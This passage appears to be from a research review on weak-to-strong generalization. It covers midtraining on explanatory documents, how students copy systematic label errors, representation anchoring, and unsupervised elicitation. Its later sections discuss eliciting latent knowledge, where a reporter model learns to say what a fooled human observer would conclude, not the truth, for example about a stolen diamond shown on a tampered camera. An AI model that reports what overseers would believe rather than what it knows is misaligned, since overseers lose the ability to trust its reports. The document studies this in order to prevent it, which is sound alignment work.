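Midtraining withstood contradictory demonstrations better when Baines and colleagues repeated the harmful-behaviour tests from model spec midtraining. They replaced a share of the good demonstrations with opposites written by a language model. When 2% were replaced, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful behaviour rose from 6% to 31% with the midtraining documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents still lowered the rate by 34 percentage points, compared with 38 when no demonstrations were replaced. When 20% were replaced, the model with documents reached 67%, the same rate as before any of this training.

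Li and colleagues reported that midtraining was robust to opposing examples. But in that test, the midtrained model already misbehaved about half the time without any opposing examples, compared with 5% in their main result, so it had less room to get worse.

The results of the two experiments may differ because the training resembled the test more closely in one of them. The ship demonstrations showed the model exactly what to do in the cases the researchers later tested, while the opposing examples of harmful behaviour were quite unlike the test. A student trained on weak labels is normally tested on the same task, so the ship experiment is probably the better guide to that case.

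### Later training that contradicts nothing

A raised concept can also fade without being contradicted. In another version of the ship experiment, every demonstration followed the charter, but only five of its seven rules for choosing between crews affected the choice. Models with and without charter documents learned those five almost perfectly. On cases that depended on the other two, the documents raised how often the models followed the charter from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models still got these cases wrong about half the time or more, although the documents had explained the rules repeatedly.

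Some of the benefit of documents may come from the examples in them. After ambiguous demonstrations, Gemma 3 12B followed the charter 22% of the time without any documents and 65% of the time with the full charter documents. When Baines and colleagues removed all worked examples from the documents and kept only descriptions, the rate was 37%.

They also invented a programming language, Python 4, and trained models on documents about it. They then trained the models on programs that used four of its unusual rules but not four others. Use of the missing rules fell from 75% to 50% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 48% to 9% in Gemma 4 12B. If this carries over to weak labels, a student could lose the aspects of reply quality that its training pairs don't test. For instance, the documents might explain both accuracy and clarity, but if the pairs differ mainly in clarity, the student may come to judge by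 clarity alone.

The type of training matters too. Baines and colleagues replaced the ambiguous demonstrations with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for picking the right crew in cases where both rules agreed. Without written reasoning, the documents raised how often Gemma 4 26B followed the charter by only about 8 points, and the model mostly chose by price with or without them. With written reasoning, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

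OpenAI compared models trained on documents about AIs behaving well with models trained on documents about AIs behaving badly. Their later training included reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, but no safety training. Afterward, the models still differed on questions close to the documents, but by less than in the study that first used them. On most of the chat tests, alignment improved as reinforcement learning went on, whichever documents the model had been trained on.

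In that earlier study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues found that the effects persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit. The two studies differed in both their models and their later training, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of documents about Anthropic's constitution could last through reinforcement learning. The effects of midtraining can evidently survive a lot of unrelated training, but a developer can't assume that they will.

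### Which errors a student copies

A supervisor that is right 75% of the time contradicts the intended concept on a quarter of its labels, far more than 2%. Students often do better than such supervisors even when the concept's salience isn't raised first, so the share of wrong labels can't be all that matters. If it were, raising the concept's salience would have little chance of working.

In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues tested the effect of different kinds of error. They trained linear probes on a language model's frozen activations for science questions, using some probes as supervisors and others as students. Each supervisor could use only some of the features, while its student could use all of them and so could copy the supervisor exactly. The students barely improved on their supervisors.

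The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by randomly flipping some correct labels. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers added random errors to the labels of a probe that used 300 features. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of the original probe, which means it removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

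For example, suppose that 100 questions look alike to the student and the right answer to each is yes. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the student is trained on 75 yeses and 25 noes. It fits these labels best by giving yes a probability of 75%, so it answers yes every time and is always right. Now suppose that the student can tell the questions apart by length, and that the errors are all on the longest quarter. It can then fit every label by answering yes to the short questions and no to the long ones, which makes it wrong as often as its supervisor.

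Burns and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned whole language models. They made several sets of labels with the same error rate, and PGR varied widely between them. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak supervisor, they often improved for a while before they began to copy its errors. They began copying much sooner when the errors were on the longest questions.

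This fits Li and Cai's result that a linear student inherits only the errors it can represent.

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt. Each question ended with a statement that "I think this is" correct or incorrect, according to the weak label, and asked the student what it thought. The labels were exactly as accurate as before, but the student could now fit them all, including the wrong ones, by repeating a word. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the extra loss term that rewards confidence, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though this varied a lot between tasks.

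### From 2% to a quarter of the labels

These experiments suggest that the number of wrong labels matters less than whether they consistently favour one rival concept that the student can easily learn. This is an inference, because nobody seems to have raised a concept's salience and then varied the structure of the errors.

A small calculation makes the comparison more precise. Let *A* be the share of labels that match the intended concept, *R* the share that match a rival, and *D* the share of examples on which the concept and the rival disagree. If there are two possible answers, then wherever the concept and the rival agree, the label matches both or neither. Any difference between *A* and *R* must therefore come from the disagreements. The share of disagreements on which the label sides with the intended concept is

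½ + (*A* − *R*) / 2*D*

The table applies the formula to three possible patterns of error in a weak supervisor that is right 75% of the time. It also includes the ship demonstrations, where the formula works because every choice follows at least one of the two rules.

| Training labels | Match the concept | Match the rival | Concept and rival disagree | Label then sides with the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
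| Ships, 2% conflicting | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Ships, 10% for each rule | 90% | 90% | 20% | 50% |
| Weak supervisor, random errors | 75% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Weak supervisor, every error follows an opinion that is right half the time | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Weak supervisor, rival is its own judgement | 75% | 100% | 25% | 0% |

The second row is another experiment by Baines and colleagues. In 80% of the demonstrations the two rules agreed, in 10% the assistant chose the charter over profit, and in 10% it chose profit over the charter. This mixture removed most of the documents' benefit, even though the data no longer favoured either rule, which might have let the documents decide between them. The model had seen about 800 examples for each rule in cases where the two disagreed, and it may have learned that either rule could apply in such cases.

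Documents might therefore help least in the cases where developers most need them. When the label errors are random, the labels already fit the concept better than any particular rival, and students do well without documents. At 50%, the data is balanced and prior salience should matter most, but the only available result is discouraging.

The last row is the hardest to interpret. It describes every weak supervisor, because a supervisor's own judgement always fits its labels perfectly. On this measure, weak labels are as bad as the conflicting ship demonstrations, and there are many more of them. The difference is how easy the rival concept is to learn. Picking the cheapest crew is a simple rule, and repeating an answer from the prompt is even simpler. A small model's judgement of chat replies may be a mixture of many weak habits. A student would need a lot of data to learn them all, and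 raising the salience of quality could give quality a useful advantage in the meantime.

The one result with a real weak supervisor is consistent with this. In Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiment, the gain from generative fine-tuning lasted through a full epoch of training on labels that were often wrong. The ship experiment may therefore understate how well the concept survives labels from today's weak supervisors. It may be a better guide to a future in which the supervisors are people and the students predict people very well.

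Anyone with the ship models could test this directly with fairly little work, by keeping the charter documents and making a quarter of the demonstrations wrong. In one version the wrong choices would be random, in another the wrong choice would always be the cheapest crew, and in a third the wrong choices would follow a complicated rule that is hard to learn. If consistency and ease of learning are what matter, the documents should help most in the third version.

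### Keeping the student close to its starting point

A developer could also try to protect the concept while the student trains on weak labels. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposes representation anchoring, which penalises the student for moving its internal activations too far from those of the pretrained model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the student, runs both on every reply and minimises

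loss on weak labels + *λ* · (average squared difference in activations)

The second term compares the two models' final-layer activations at each word of the replies, and *λ* sets the term's weight. The developer discards the copy after training. In one measured run, the method took about 14% longer than ordinary training.

The researchers trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others about the same concept, either helpfulness or harmlessness. This is a reasonable test for competing features, because a feature that fits one dataset's labels may not fit another's. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on Llama 3.2 1B's labels for the HelpSteer3 dataset. Each figure is the student's gain over its supervisor, in points of accuracy.

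| Training method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | 1.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Early stopping | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.3 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 2.7 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Representation anchoring | 3.6 | 8.2 | 7.9 |

Every method that kept the student closer to its starting point beat training on weak labels alone. This fits Awano and Suzuki's proof that stopping early preserves pretrained features for other tasks. Anchoring had the best overall balance and came first or tied for first in 41 of 60 comparisons across datasets and models. But Qwen3-8B trained on HelpSteer3 still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful, and changing the anchoring strength or the layer did not fix this. The lowest of the three anchoring strengths (*λ*) worked best, so the student also needs some freedom to change during training.

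None of these students first went through a step to raise the concept's salience. If one did, it would be natural to make the frozen copy after that step, so that the penalty would protect any gain in salience.

Anchoring may not be enough, because it preserves what the student represents, including reply length and anything else the supervisor might follow. The part of a reward model that turns activations into a score is new and can use any of these features. In Burns and colleagues' probe experiment, the activations were frozen, and students still copied their supervisors' systematic errors. In the ship experiment, the model kept its knowledge of the charter even without anchoring, but stopped acting on it.

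Protecting the student's *choice* between concepts would require a different penalty, applied to changes in its answers in cases where the intended concept and the rival disagree. The developer would have to know what the rival is to find those cases.

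## How much must be known about the concept in advance

A developer may have text from a task, a name for the intended concept, an explanation of it, or the ability to label examples correctly. Having one of these doesn't guarantee having the others. People can often judge chat replies without being able to state a rule. An engineer can name and explain the concept of secure code, but can't reliably label a million lines of code as safe or unsafe. Weak labels matter most in cases like this, where the developer lacks correct labels.

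The table shows what each way of raising a concept's salience needs before training on weak labels begins.

| Step | Text from the task | Name | Explanation | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative fine-tuning | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prompt with an instruction | No | Yes | No | No |
| Prompt with worked examples | A few examples | Helps | No | Random labels sometimes do nearly as well |
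| Explanatory documents | No | Yes | Yes | No, but worked examples help |
| Steering with a difference of means | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless a language model can write the examples from a description |

The developer needs to know slightly more than the first row lists, because choosing the text requires some idea of the concept, as with Radford and colleagues' choice of product reviews.

Writing explanatory documents requires the most advance knowledge of the concept. A developer who can write correct worked examples for them can presumably label some data too, and in the ship-dispatch experiment a few demonstrations that distinguished the two rules worked about as well as a great many documents. Documents therefore seem most useful for concepts that people can explain but can't apply at scale, such as whether every step of a very long calculation is right.

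### Naming a concept without labelling it

The best evidence that a name can stand in for labels comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, where a pretrained model labels its own training data. Each item ends with a claim that names the concept, for example that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B, and the model has to call the claim true or false. The method looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

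*α* · (sum of the labels' log-probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

Each label's log-probability is computed by the model given all the other examples and their labels. The sum is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model can learn from the examples. A contradiction is a pair of labels that can't both be right, such as "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Without the penalty for contradictions, a set that labels every claim true could score well, and on chat preferences the search nearly always ended with a set like that.

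Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. It gives a few examples (typically eight) random labels.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most likely in light of the rest.
3. It changes labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. It keeps the result if the score has risen. If the score has fallen, it keeps the result only with some probability, which is lower for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

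The search can return to examples it has already labelled, so wrong initial labels do limited damage. Even when all of them were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

One task was to read two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and say which the man wrote. Five human annotators got 60% right on the test pairs. A model fine-tuned on the labels from the search got 79.7%, compared with 80.5% for one fine-tuned on correct labels. The annotators understood the question but would have made poor supervisors, so on this task knowing what to ask was more useful than being able to answer.

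Naming the concept wasn't enough by itself, though. On chat preferences and school mathematics, simply asking the model about each claim gave about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The method also needed unlabelled examples and a rule for spotting contradictions. On the blog posts, the search must have done more than show the model the format, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that examples with random labels made accuracy worse on that task.

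Correct labels also keep an advantage on harder material. The researchers trained reward models from Claude 4 Sonnet's pretrained model, using the claim that one output was more helpful, harmless and honest than another. The reward model trained on 5,000 self-labelled comparisons beat one trained on 512 human-labelled comparisons by 6% on average, but a reward model trained on 5,000 human-labelled comparisons did better still on average. On two difficult test sets, the model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, while most of the others were close to chance.

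### A preference nobody named

The same researchers built a task that their method was bound to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, only one of which contained the word "sun". That poem was always the right answer. The prompt asked only which poem was better, and Llama 70B's self-generated labels led to accuracy no better than chance.

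This is the reverse of the blog task. Anyone could label these poems perfectly by searching for the word "sun", and Llama can certainly detect it, but nothing led the model to connect the sun with being better. Mentioning the sun in the prompt would probably have fixed this.

Weak labels would probably have fixed it too. Suppose a supervisor sees 100 pairs and picks the sun poem in 75 of them. Compare two hypotheses, that the labels follow the sun 75% of the time and that they have nothing to do with it. The odds shift towards the sun by a factor of

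0.75⁷⁵ × 0.25²⁵ / 0.5¹⁰⁰ ≈ 480,000

A model that initially gave a very low probability to the sun being the criterion would have to raise it after 100 labels, even if some were wrong. A developer with weak labels can therefore probably use a vaguer name than a developer with none, as long as the name fits the concept better than it fits the supervisor's mistakes.

### Hidden uses of correct labels

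A method that trains without correct labels can still depend on them for choosing the prompt, the layer to read or steer, the steering strength and when to stop training. In a published experiment, researchers can try several settings, measure each one's accuracy against correct labels and report the best, but a developer with only weak labels can't.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a comparison with contrast-consistent search, which finds a direction in the activations but doesn't determine which end of it means "true". The paper reports results for the more accurate end at the most accurate layer. It discloses this, and choosing the end this way follows the original method's practice. The resulting accuracy was 67% on school mathematics, 63% on TruthfulQA and 53% on chat preferences.

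The last figure may be due to chance. Over 933 comparisons, the size of their chat test set, the accuracy of pure guessing has a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Choosing the better of the two ends raises the expected accuracy from 50% to 51.3%. Also choosing the best of 32 independent guessers, as if each came from a different layer, raises it to about 54%. Real layers aren't independent, so the true inflation is probably smaller, but a probe that had found nothing could plausibly have scored 53%.

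The hidden labels helped the rival method in this case, so they don't weaken the paper's main result. For their own method, the researchers adjusted *α* according to how quickly the search accepted new labels, without looking at validation data, and a developer could do the same.

Canavan and colleagues used the layer where contrast-consistent search worked best on unmodified mathematics problems, and they used correct labels to choose the end of each unsupervised probe's direction. Their probes did badly on misleading data even with this help, so the negative conclusion stands. But the scores may be higher than a developer would get without it.

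Correct labels can also influence which methods researchers publish. Burns and colleagues say they checked results against correct labels many times while developing their methods. To limit this influence, they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks. The held-out tasks do little to limit it in the reward-modelling results, which include the gain from generative fine-tuning.

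Some of these choices require much less information than others. If a probe is 80% accurate in one direction and 20% in the other, five correct labels will identify the right direction 94% of the time. Weak labels can also identify it. With 100 labels that are each right 75% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the probe's, the chance of choosing the wrong direction is about 0.1%.

Choosing between two good prompts takes far more correct labels. Suppose the prompts give different answers on 10% of examples, and one is 2 points more accurate. The gap reaches two standard errors only after about 1,000 of these labels, and a developer with that many might do better by training on them. Weak labels are a poor substitute, as they are for early stopping, because they favour agreement with the supervisor.

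A developer could instead fix every setting in advance on a different task that has correct labels. This assumes that the best settings carry over, and there may be no visible sign if they don't. Canavan and colleagues warn that an inadequate method could go unnoticed until it fails catastrophically, because nobody can check the tasks that most need such methods.

### When the name fits two concepts

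In the poem task, the name was too vague. A harder problem arises when even the clearest possible name fits both the truth and what a person would say.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery, and part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan. The developers train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on answers from people who watch the video.

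Now suppose that a plan lets a thief take the diamond and makes the camera show a fake one. To predict this video, the system has to represent the tampering somehow. People who watch the video see a diamond and say that it is safe. The reporter could have learned either of two ways to answer:

- A **direct translator** reports what the system itself represents about the diamond, and says that it is gone.
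- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that it is there.

In simplified form, the two give the values of *y* that maximise

translator: P(*Y* = *y* | the system's evidence)

simulator: P(*Y* = *y* | the person's evidence)

where *Y* is the true state of the diamond. The two answers agree whenever the person is right. If the person is ever wrong in the training data, the simulator fits the labels better. If the person is never wrong, the two fit equally well, and nothing in the labels favours the translator.

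Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this into two theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is the simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce the simulator. Their example is a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the model could have learned to predict the engineer's labels rather than judge the code, and the difference would appear only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

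The first theorem describes a model that fits its feedback perfectly. Real students stop well short of that, so the theorem doesn't rule out weak-to-strong generalization, even though weak supervisors make plenty of learnable mistakes. The second theorem assumes that training has no bias toward any one of several equally capable models. Raising a concept's salience is an attempt to create such a bias. The theorem doesn't show that this attempt must fail, but it does show that the bias has to come from something other than the feedback.

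A prompt may not make the intended concept the more salient one. For science questions, Burns and colleagues used an instruction to respond with 1 if the answer is correct. In the text a model learns from, people call an answer correct when they *believe* it is correct, so the instruction fits the simulator as well as the translator and could make either more prominent. Asking for the truth rather than what people think does not guarantee that the translator becomes more prominent, because people also claim to be giving the truth, often just before saying something false. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a request to avoid myths did improve accuracy on TruthfulQA, but a simulation of an informed person would have improved in the same way, because informed people already know those myths are wrong.

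Explanatory documents have this problem too, perhaps more severely. A document about checking code describes what a careful engineer looks for. Training on thousands of these documents could teach the student to judge code better, or to better predict what careful engineers would conclude, and its answers would differ only on bugs that careful engineers miss.

### Knowledge that separates the two

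The developer needs a set of cases where the truth and the supervisor's opinion differ and the developer knows the truth. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. The operator knows about the tampering because they did it, so their label is right where an observer's would be wrong. A developer could similarly have an engineer plant a subtle bug in code. This takes less knowledge than labelling arbitrary code, since the engineer only has to know about the bug they planted.

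Christiano and colleagues don't think this solves the problem in the worst case. A reporter could simulate a more thorough person who checks for every trick an operator might have thought of. This reporter would get all the new examples right and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. But a student with a weak supervisor today would improve a lot by saying what a very thorough person would say instead of what its supervisor would say.

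Another option is to give the two concepts different names. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes rewriting training text so that most statements take the form "someone claimed x", with details such as the source and date. The rewriting would reserve plain statements of fact for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses whose truth the model has to estimate. A developer could then ask about x itself instead of what someone would claim. With weak labels, the developer would record that the supervisor *said* reply B was better and leave the model to estimate whether it was.

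The proposal would put the distinction into all of the training text, which one instruction in a prompt can't do. But Bengio and colleagues don't give a finished algorithm for the rewriting, only a description of what it must achieve. They also accept that wording alone can't determine what a factual statement means, and that the rest of the evidence has to do so. A model could presumably still learn to treat plain statements as the claims of a particularly reliable author.

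### Why the problem may look easier today

Burns and colleagues list the human simulator, an issue they call imitation saliency, among the main ways their experiments may mislead. Their students had learned to predict human text, not the answers of a smaller language model, so the weak supervisor's way of judging was probably not very salient to them. A step that makes reply quality more salient than a small model's habits might not make it more salient than a future student's knowledge of the person who wrote the labels.

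The same concern is one reason they focus on fine-tuning instead of prompting. They suggest that a prompt encourages a model to continue with a useful kind of human text, while fine-tuning rewards the right answer however the model reaches it. If so, naming a concept in a prompt may work less well as models learn things that no person has written. But fine-tuning on a person's labels still has this problem, because it also rewards the model for predicting what that person would say.

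Their other concern is pretraining leakage. The pretraining data almost certainly contained science questions like those in the benchmarks, with good human answers, but it would contain no such examples for knowledge beyond what people have.

To test whether weak supervision can work without them, Burns and colleagues used images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used networks pretrained with DINO, which learns from images without labels. The researchers froze these networks and trained a linear classifier on their activations, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images, and tested it on another 10,000.

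| | Smaller student (ResNet-50) | Larger student (ViT-B/8) |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| Student after weak labels | 60.7% | 64.2% |
| Student after correct labels | 63.7% | 74.9% |
| PGR | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, although neither had seen category labels in pretraining. This is good evidence that weak labels can bring out a concept that isn't named in the pretraining data. The students also couldn't be prompted with a category's name, so the partly wrong labels were their only information about the concept they were meant to learn.

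The result doesn't resolve the worry about imitation. A network trained only on images has no model of what people say, and probably no ready-made model of AlexNet's mistakes, so it could hardly have acted as a human simulator. People can also recognise the categories and had already labelled them. A closer test would need a student that predicts its supervisor very well and has learned something that neither the supervisor nor the pretraining text contains.
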